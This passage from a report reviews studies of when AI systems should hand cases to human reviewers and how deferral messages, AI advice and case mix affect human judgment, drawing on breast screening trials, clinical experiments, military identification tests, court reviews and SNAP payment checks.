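Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on disagreement as a trigger, because later diagnoses show who was right. In many European programmes, two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, an arbiter decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

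*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,402 screenings in southern Denmark, of which 7,438 went to an arbiter. The published rates imply that this 3 per cent of screenings contained about a fifth of all the cancers, so disagreement was a good guide to which cases needed another look.

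The arbiter, usually one of the most experienced radiologists, recalled 91 per cent of the women with cancer and cleared 53 per cent of those without. Overall, the arbiter was right in about 55 per cent of cases, and the errors were about 3,300 unnecessary recalls and only about 36 missed cancers. The trigger's larger weakness was that it missed nearly 500 cancers in women whom both readers had cleared, though many of these tumours may not have been visible at the time.

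In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google system in 45,602 past cases from two London centres. Some of the researchers worked for Google. Pairs of readers acted as arbiters, and at one centre they also reviewed recalls on which the human and the AI agreed. The arbiters correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 (74 per cent) of 3,124 women without cancer whom it had flagged, but wrongly overruled it on 93 women with cancer.

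Most of those 93 cancers were found only after the original screening, up to about three years later. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader had together flagged about a third of such cancers. After arbitration, the figure was between 8 and 9 per cent, so the arbiters removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection. They had some reason to doubt the AI's marks, because in the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 and the tumour and nothing else in only 24.

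In a trial in Stockholm, doctors discussed the flagged images and recalled 4.6 per cent of the women flagged only by AI, compared with 14.2 per cent of those flagged by one radiologist alone. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that 22 per cent of the recalls after an AI-only flag found cancer, compared with 3.4 per cent of those after a flag from one radiologist. That is about ten cancers found per 1,000 women flagged only by AI, and five per 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist. The doctors seem to have wanted stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags, and only longer follow-up can show how many cancers they missed as a result.

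Software can also show the conflict while the first person is still looking at the image. In the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a warning appeared when a radiologist called an image normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Across 260,739 screenings, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women in those accepted cases had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 warnings, although a second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the warning.

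An AI reader can greatly increase the number of disagreements. Arbitrations rose by 142 per cent at one of the London centres and 22 per cent at the other, though total reading time fell by an estimated 36 and 44 per cent. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), two people disagreed about blocked veins in the eye on at most 0.3 per cent of images, while a person and the AI disagreed on 7.3 per cent. An organisation should measure how often its reviewers and the AI disagree before it decides how many arbiters it needs.

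### Which conflicts should stop an action?

A system that stopped for every conflict would stop too often to be useful. Liu and colleagues cite research in which a quarter of factual questions brought up contradictory web pages, even though the questions were clear. At that rate, an intelligence unit would have to hold one report in four.

The unit can decide which conflicts matter by assuming each side is right in turn and asking whether its own decision would change. With the losses used earlier, boarding a ship is the better choice only when the chance that it carries weapons parts is above 80 per cent.

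| Two sources' estimates | Action if each is right | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 40% | Let the ship go in both cases | Records the conflict |
| 70% and 90% | Let it go, or board | Holds the boarding and asks why they differ |
| 85% and 95% | Board in both cases | Records the conflict |

A trigger based on the size of the gap would stop more readily for 5 and 40 per cent than for 70 and 90. If the system only records a conflict, that disagreement doesn't hold up the action, but another trigger still might, such as the one for any boarding by force.

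Whether a conflict matters also depends on the planned action. If reports disagree on whether a ship has a crew of 18 or 40, that has little bearing on what is in its hold but matters a great deal to a team preparing to board it. So the system should test again whether a conflict matters each time the plan changes.

A trivial conflict can occasionally be a sign of a serious one. If two sources give lengths for the ship that differ by 60 metres, they may be describing different ships. The reviewer should therefore be able to open the list of recorded conflicts, and the unit's random checks should include some of these conflicts.

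## Does being handed a case change how people judge it?

Developers usually estimate the benefit of a handoff without carrying one out. They take past cases for which they have both the system's answers and the answers people gave on their own, work out which cases the system would have handed over, and fill in the people's old answers for those. Then:

team accuracy = (share the system keeps × its accuracy on those cases) + (share it hands over × people's accuracy on those cases when working alone)

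The last term assumes that a reviewer who is told the system has handed over a case will judge it as if there had never been a system. The earlier formulas for when to hand over a case make the same assumption, because they give the reviewer a fixed error rate.

Suppose a system keeps 90 per cent of cases and gets 95 per cent of them right, while people working alone get 70 per cent of the rest right. The estimated overall accuracy is 92.5 per cent. If the handoff itself lowers people's accuracy to 60 per cent, the true figure is 91.5 per cent. Reviewers are then making a third more mistakes, but a manager would hardly notice the one-point drop in overall accuracy.

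### Four messages about the same images

An early direct test used photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, most of which contain no animal. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built a system that removed the empty images and passed the doubtful 1 per cent to people. The system was right on about 98 per cent of the images it decided itself and 58 per cent of those it passed on. The researchers estimated that this would cut a month's checking from about 302 hours to 3.

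The researchers then showed 80 of the doubtful images to 198 people recruited online and asked whether each image contained an animal. They chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half. Each image came with one of four messages. The last two figures in the table are approximate because they were calculated from published averages.

| What the message contained | People's accuracy |
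|---|---|
| Nothing about the model | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% |
| Both | about 59% |

People did best when they knew the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction. The researchers think participants took the notice as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but the researchers didn't measure how long people spent on each image. The experiment also had no true "no AI" condition. Everyone had heard about the model and practised with it, and the four messages were mixed together, so an image without a message may have looked routine beside one marked as deferred.

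Compared with no message, seeing the model's prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. Before seeing the predictions, people already agreed with about 70 per cent of the right ones but only about 45 per cent of the wrong ones, so more people could be misled by a wrong prediction than corrected by a right one.

These figures give a rough rule for when to show the prediction. If the model is right with probability p, showing its prediction changes people's accuracy by:

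5.1 × p − 8.7 × (1 − p) percentage points

Showing the model's prediction is better than hiding it only if the model is right on more than about 63 per cent of the cases it hands over. This model was right on 58 per cent of the images it passed on, so hiding its prediction is slightly better. A system that is right on three-quarters of the cases it hands over might do better to show its answer, if people respond in the same way.

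Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data or for more expert reviewers. Two wildlife specialists who took the same survey also did better with the deferral notice, but the messages affected them in slightly different ways. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes another experiment, by Hemmer and colleagues, in which handing cases to people improved their performance and satisfaction whether or not they knew about the handoff. Some of the benefit may therefore come from which cases people receive, regardless of what they are told.

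### Clinicians and the missing prediction

In the Serengeti test, each case either came with a prediction or did not, but many security systems answer several questions about each case and may leave some to a person. The closest evidence comes from medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, a condition in which patients struggle to breathe.

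Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. Each disease has its own standard treatment, so every case called for three separate decisions. The AI gave each disease a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more meaning the patient probably had it.

Each clinician judged nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to a version that hid the predictions likely to mislead them. The screen showed "the model defers to you" in place of each hidden prediction, and the scores for the other diseases stayed visible. Three of the six cases contained at least one of these misleading predictions. The table covers only the decisions to which those predictions applied.

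| | No AI | Misleading predictions shown | Misleading predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unneeded treatments almost back to their original level but did not reduce missed ones. A simulation based on clinicians working alone would have predicted that they would miss 31 per cent of needed treatments, but they missed 42 per cent. In this condition, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

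The accuracy estimate of 62 per cent has a margin of error from 47 to 75 per cent. The difference between 62 and 55 per cent was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Tiredness might explain part of that increase, because the cases without AI always came first. But if tiredness had made clinicians tick fewer treatments, they should also have given fewer unneeded ones, and that figure stayed the same.

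The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. They hid 28 of the 135, and the model was right on only about 10 per cent of those. A working system would not know the diagnoses in advance and would have to rely on something like a confidence score, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide more of the right ones. The recovery from 50 to 55 per cent is therefore probably better than a real system would achieve with the same clinicians. The missed treatments are harder to blame on the choice of predictions, since nearly all the hidden ones were wrong. They seem to come from how clinicians reacted to the message.

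That reaction was stronger among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work. In this group of 181, the share of needed treatments they missed rose from 30 per cent without AI to 43 per cent when the model deferred. Among the 78 who had used one, it rose only from 35 to 37 per cent. The increase was 11 points for doctors and 10 for physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have less training. The study was too small to test these differences properly, and experience with AI may not be the cause, because the experienced group was also older and included more doctors.

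### When silence looks like an all-clear

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, or they may have given less thought to the disease without a score because those with visible scores came to mind more easily. The first explanation would be surprising, because everyone in that group had to pass a check before continuing, by selecting a statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. If that explanation is right, people can understand a rule on an instruction page and still not apply it an hour or even ten minutes later.

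Suppose a port's screening system reports "firearms, 85", "drugs, 10" and "explosives, the model defers" for a container. An officer with a few minutes will probably look for firearms. If the officer finds one, they may consider the container explained and never properly check for explosives. If there are no firearms, the officer can easily treat the missing explosives score like the low score for drugs.

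In fact a deferral often makes a threat more likely. Suppose one container in 100 holds something dangerous, and the system defers on 20 per cent of the dangerous containers but only 2 per cent of the harmless ones, because the dangerous ones look stranger:

dangerous containers handed over, per 10,000 = 100 × 0.20 = 20

harmless containers handed over, per 10,000 = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

share of handed-over containers that are dangerous = 20 ÷ 218 ≈ 9%

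A deferral raises the chance that a container is dangerous from 1 to about 9 per cent, so an officer who treats it as an all-clear becomes less suspicious when the risk has risen. If officers reacted as the clinicians did, they would miss about 39 of the 92 dangerous containers in every 1,000 handed over, instead of about 29. Port officers may react differently, since their job is to look for threats.

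People can also lose confidence in a judgment they have already made when the AI doesn't mention it. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), people counted shapes in an image and then saw a set of possible counts from an AI that had examined a noisy version of it. When the set left out a correct first answer, people sometimes abandoned that answer. An analyst who suspects explosives could likewise lose confidence if the system's list of possible contents leaves them out.

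As with the blank radar screen in 1983, a display should therefore distinguish a question the system has answered "no" from one it has not answered. For the container, the message could be "Explosives: not assessed. About one in 11 containers like this one has been dangerous." The figure would have to come from the port's own records. Nobody has tested whether such a message would prevent the error.

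### When most of the cases look alike

A handoff also changes the mix of cases a person sees, because a system tends to hand over some kinds more than others. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. About 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods handed over 10 per cent of all the images, they handed over 38 to 48 per cent of those with a collapsed lung.

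To test whether an uneven mix of cases affects people's judgments, the researchers had 226 volunteers sort 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth". One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. All three groups got the same instructions and no feedback. Two of the figures below are calculated from the published averages.

| Mix of images | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies |
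|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 72% | about 78% |
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | about 65% |

People did worst on whichever type was common. In airport screening, by contrast, people tend to miss the rare item. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people expect right answers to be mixed up. A student taking a multiple-choice exam, for example, starts to doubt the sixth "B" in a row. In the two lopsided groups, the longer someone had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they changed it. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main result, so it needs another test.

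The volunteers had no reason to expect one type of galaxy to be more common, whereas an airport screener knows that bombs are rare. A reviewer who receives cases from a new system may be more like the volunteers. If nine in ten of those cases are harmless and nobody has told the reviewer, the reviewer may start to see threats that aren't there. If nine in ten are real, the reviewer may start dismissing real threats. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, which is easy to do, but they haven't tested it.

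### Advice in a military task

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more images, each shown for 7 or 10 seconds with parts of the aircraft obscured.

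Participants gave their own answer first. Most then received a recommendation from a source the researchers described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing. They could keep their answer or change it. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

How often people switched after AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers see this as a little knowledge making people overconfident, which is plausible. But three-quarters of participants scored below about a third of the maximum on the knowledge scale, so the estimate for the top of the scale comes from relatively few people. Some of the advice was right, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake.

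People who did well in the practice rounds changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice image right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. This may be sensible, since a person who can't tell the aircraft apart has little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates are 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for age,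 sex, practice scores and views of AI.

The researchers think military training may be the reason, since West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. But the cadets also got 77 per cent of the practice images right, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than chance. The statistical adjustment may not fully account for such a large gap. People were also not randomly assigned to West Point, and the two surveys were three years apart. Encouragingly, cadets switched nearly twice as often for well-tested sources as for untested ones, while the comparable public hardly distinguished between them.

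According to the study, both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice, and they rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials roughly matches what the design would produce if the researchers counted every easier image with AI advice, even when the participant was already right and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the machine.

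For review triggers, the biggest gap in both studies is that they can't show what happens when the system gives no advice. Some images came with a message that the participant's team couldn't be reached, which is fairly close to a deferral. But participants couldn't change their answers after seeing the message, so the researchers could not measure its effect. It is therefore unknown whether soldiers would miss more enemy aircraft after a deferral, as the clinicians missed more diseases.

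### Asked to oversee, people do the work again

A person who receives a case may also misunderstand the job. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops with 12 experienced graders from computer science and psychology. An AI had marked 82 student answers, and the graders had 20 minutes to check its work. The researchers told them that university rules required a person to oversee the system and find possible errors.

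Most of the graders started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. With less than 15 seconds for each answer, they couldn't finish, and many found the work frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back "old habits of grading exams". Nobody had told them which answers to check, and the AI's output didn't show which marks were uncertain.

Marking an answer independently is a good way to find errors, and a reviewer with one ship to consider should do much the same. This doesn't work when there are too many cases, and the graders soon looked for shortcuts. Some checked answers with full marks or none, because they expected the AI to do worse on those. Others looked for students who had narrowly failed. A few picked the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a good reason to have a trigger choose the cases.

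The graders also cared whether a correction would raise or lower a student's mark. One who looked for marks the AI had wrongly given felt bad about taking them away, while another who looked for students it had wrongly failed found the work more satisfying. A reviewer who dislikes making one kind of correction may look less hard for the errors that require it. In a security unit, for example, an officer may be reluctant to cancel an operation that colleagues have spent days planning.

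At the end, the groups sketched ways to improve the screens. Two groups removed the button for accepting each answer because it encouraged people to mark everything, and one separated finding errors from fixing them. Another wanted to start with the answers on which the AI had the lowest confidence, "where they need me most". With only twelve graders, the study can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, and the researchers didn't test the new designs.

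### Judging first, practice and more time

One popular remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This should help, because a wrong answer from the machine can't influence a judgment already made. But everyone in the two aircraft experiments answered first, so those experiments can't show whether this works better than seeing the advice straight away. Answering first doesn't protect people completely, since some people in those experiments, and some of the people counting shapes, still gave up right answers for wrong ones.

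The German breast-screening software described earlier uses this order, warning radiologists only after they have called an image normal. The order also creates a useful record. If an analyst writes "harmless, 70 per cent" before opening the system's answer, a supervisor can later see whether the system improved or worsened the analyst's judgment. This adds a few minutes per case, which may be too much for a team with hundreds of alerts.

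A more selective approach is to show the machine's answer only where it is likely to help. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate this for each case:

value of showing = chance of a human error without the answer − chance of a human error with it

They learn the value of showing the answer from records in which one person judged each case with the answer and another judged it without. Because these records show how people behave in both situations, this approach also avoids the assumption behind the usual simulations. The best rule is then to show the answer where the value is positive and, if the system can show it only so often, to start with the highest values.

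In tests on existing data, this rule did better than always showing the answer or never showing it. In two experiments with people, it did at least as well as letting participants decide when to ask for help. People seemed to follow advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had requested it, which may have reduced the rule's advantage. A reviewer might therefore give more weight to a system's answer after clicking a button to see it, whether the answer is right or wrong.

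The evidence for training on known errors is mixed. In Li and Steyvers's study, practice with quick feedback taught people to correct for an overconfident AI. But the clinicians' comprehension check, which explained the deferral message without any practice, didn't prevent the extra misses. The cadets and the clinicians who had used AI before made fewer of the relevant errors, though neither group was chosen at random. If the curve Horowitz and Kahn found reflects cause and effect, a short introduction to AI could even make people rely on it too much. Reviewers probably need to practise on cases where the system deferred and a threat was present, and find out immediately whether they missed the threat.

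Giving people more time is the least tested remedy. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about 3 percentage points more often on the harder images, but those images also had tighter time limits, showed more heavily obscured aircraft, and always came last, so any of these differences could explain the result.

A unit can measure the effect of its own deferral message by planting threats among the cases it hands over. Half of the reviewers would see the message, and the other half would get the same cases with no mention of the system. About 300 planted threats in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in misses from 31 to 42 per cent, as seen among the clinicians. At 20 planted threats a day, as in the earlier example of network alerts, the test would take a month.

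## Do handoffs improve results where results can be measured?

A handoff can change how a reviewer judges a case, so the surest way to find out whether it helps is to run it and measure the results. A fair test compares the person alone, the system alone, and the two together under the routing rule the organisation will actually use. It measures all three against facts learned later, such as a diagnosis or the contents of a container.

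A study can make a bad result look harmless if it doesn't test the system alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (José Daniel Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed patients from written cases. Doctors without GPT-4, now an old model, scored 74 per cent, doctors with it scored 76, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. The first two scores by themselves would suggest a small benefit from using GPT-4. An agency that must by law keep a person in charge still needs the score for the system alone, because it shows whether people's changes to the system's answers tend to help or harm.

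### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

The researchers expressed these gaps as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. If scores typically spread 10 points around their average, a g of −0.23 is a gap of 2.3 points. Teams of people and AI scored 0.64 above people alone and 0.23 below the better of people alone or AI alone. The second comparison is strict because an organisation rarely knows beforehand which will do better.

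Combining people with AI improved results when the person alone was better than the AI (effect size 0.46) and worsened them when the AI alone was better (−0.54). One experiment used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Combining people with AI also worsened results on tasks that required a choice between fixed options, which is the kind of choice most security reviewers make.

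The 2024 review is good evidence that adding a person does not always help, but it barely tests selective handoffs. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's input and then made every final decision, whereas a review trigger leaves most cases to the system and sends a person the rest. Only three of the experiments fixed in advance which parts of the work each side would do, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance.

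Later syntheses haven't overturned the finding that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this loss disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again when they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new and all about generative AI. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the person or the AI by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments had tested the AI alone.

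In the new review, teams did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This is encouraging for handoffs, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways. In addition, AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### A field test in breast screening

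The strongest field test of routing by an AI score is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Two radiologists also read any mammogram the software failed to score.

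*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, shows how well the score sorted roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | about 212 |
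| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | about 14 |

About 7 per cent of the women had a score of 10, and they had 85 per cent of the cancers that radiologists found. This table can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed in women with low scores. To find out, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the readings and cancers found for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. The interval cancer numbers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

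| | AI-supported group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers, with almost no change in the rate of false alarms. The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept at most 20 per cent more of them in the AI group. They found 12 per cent fewer, with a margin of error from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. This rules out an increase above the 20 per cent limit, though only just, and doesn't show that using AI reduces interval cancers.

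Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years, so many of the extra cancers would otherwise have stayed hidden for longer than that. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks saving lives is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

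The main difficulty in applying this trial to review triggers is that it changed the routing and gave radiologists AI advice at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated. Radiologists in the AI group saw every score, and for scores of 8 or more they also saw marks on suspicious areas. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which a second reader found about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, so removing that reader from 92 per cent of examinations should, if anything, have lowered the number found. It's likely that the routing reduced the workload, while the scores and marks helped radiologists find the extra cancers.

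The trial also didn't include the software working alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on it. A radiologist read every woman's images, so the trial supports giving low-risk cases less human attention but doesn't show that they can go without any. All 16 radiologists worked at one centre, and 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging.

### Gains that exist only in old records

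CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, learns when to use a medical AI's score and when to defer to a clinician's opinion. On British cancer screening records, it gave 25 per cent fewer false positives than two readers with an arbiter, missed cancers at the same rate, and reduced the clinicians' work by 66 per cent. On chest images for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of the five AI systems tested.

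But no clinician received a case from CoDoC in this research, and Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical". The researchers used clinicians' old opinions instead of collecting new ones, and the experiment on deferral messages gives reason to doubt that shortcut. A result like this is a good reason to run a trial like MASAI, but it doesn't replace one.

### Checking debts in a Los Angeles court

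Some problems in public administration look more like an intelligence unit's, because staff have to compare a claim with many documents. One example is the default judgment, a court ruling for one side because the other never responded. At the largest trial court in the United States, in Los Angeles, staff receive up to 30,000 requests for these judgments from debt collectors each year and have about four minutes for each.

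Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the collector. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented the ruling and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount awarded.

Sixty-six law students then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the 408 reviews came from students with an AI assistant, which judged whether a case met each legal requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. The table also includes the assistant's accuracy when it worked alone.

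| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Together | Fewer errors than students alone | Time saved | Defective cases among 204 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the legal time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% | 47% | 34% | 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% | 62% | 30% | 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% | 48% | 31% | 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% | 44% | 18% | 6 |
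| Proof of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 60% | 7% | 0 |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 57% | 30% | 0 |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 5% | 24% | 18 |

Only the first three reductions in errors were statistically significant. The students and the AI together did slightly better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though these differences could be due to chance. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, perhaps because they could compare each recommendation with the quoted passage.

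Accuracy is a poor measure here because so few cases were defective. When students checked the date of last payment, the published rates imply that those working alone found 29 of the 32 defective cases and wrongly rejected about 42 valid ones. Those with the AI found 31 and wrongly rejected about 23. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When they checked the chain of ownership, accuracy was 5 points higher with the AI, but each group found only three of the six defective cases.

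In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented a ruling. The court had rejected none of the six. Students without AI rejected about eight of the 11 such cases they saw, and students with AI about nine. A written checklist and more time may therefore have helped more than the AI did, although the students also rejected many valid cases. Because people reviewed every case, the study is about how to support a reviewer, not which cases to send to one.

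### When the system's flags decide what gets checked

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines how to choose cases for human review. SNAP is the US programme that helps poor households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6 per cent of benefits will have to pay part of the programme's benefit costs, so they want staff to catch mistakes before the money goes out.

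Chohlas-Wood used official records of past errors to simulate three ways to choose what staff check. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk and staff search them in that order. In the second, staff check only the specific discrepancies that an AI flags. The third combines the two: staff check the flagged discrepancies, then search the unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest.

The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect, that 80 per cent of its flags are real, and that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors they check. A flag takes five minutes to check. An ordinary search of one part of a case, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and finds what is wrong half the time. If one search in ten covers a real error, then:

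time per error corrected, from flags = 5 ÷ (0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 8 minutes

time per error corrected, from ordinary searches = 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 200 minutes

Checking flags takes much less work, but it leaves many errors uncorrected. Checking every flag corrects 64 per cent of the errors the AI could detect. If four in ten errors leave no trace in the documents, as when a household never mentions a job, that is only 38 per cent of all errors.

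Of the 27 states and districts that start at or above the 6 per cent limit, flags alone brought 19 below it, risk-based review 25, and the combination 26. Where risk-based review and the combination both worked, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. These figures depend on assumed detection rates, since nobody had tested such an AI on real case files. When Chohlas-Wood changed which errors the AI could detect, flags alone brought between 14 and 27 below the limit, while the combination brought between 25 and 27, because its ordinary searches could find errors the AI missed.

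The combination still had a gap because staff who checked a flag didn't look for anything else in that case. A port officer working the same way would find a firearm and never check for explosives.

### When experts disagree about what an error is

Every result so far depends on knowing the right answer. Cancer trials can get it from tissue samples and a national register. Worledge and colleagues had to use the majority view of three trained annotators instead, and experts' judgments can be a weak substitute for a known outcome.

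In a pilot for Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, ten people with clinical backgrounds each judged the same 50 decisions by medical AI systems. The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The annotators' kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. If they had called half of the decisions errors, two annotators would agree by chance 50 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean they agreed 64 per cent of the time.

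The pilot may overstate how much clinicians usually disagree. An AI judge had already flagged all 50 decisions as errors, so the sample lacked obviously good decisions, on which people would probably have agreed. The AI judge's choices were also doubtful, since clinicians in the main study confirmed only 84 of 150 errors it had identified.

Weak agreement makes a real improvement hard to see. Suppose a new trigger raises a unit's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent, and the experts who mark its work are wrong one time in five:

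measured accuracy before = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

measured accuracy after = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

The ten-point gain shrinks to six, and the unit needs more than four times as many cases to detect it. If the experts also know which cases went through the new trigger, their opinion of it may affect their marks. Chen and colleagues handled the problem in their main study by having three people judge each decision separately, without knowing which system had made it. Wide disagreements went to a senior physician. This method takes a lot of expert time, but with only one reviewer per decision, the disagreements would have gone unseen.

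The same study tested what happens after an overseer objects. The researchers stopped each AI system at its first apparent error, gave it one of several kinds of feedback, and let it continue with the patient's case.

| Feedback | Original error gone at the next decision | New, unrelated safety problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Not accepted, reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
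| The problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

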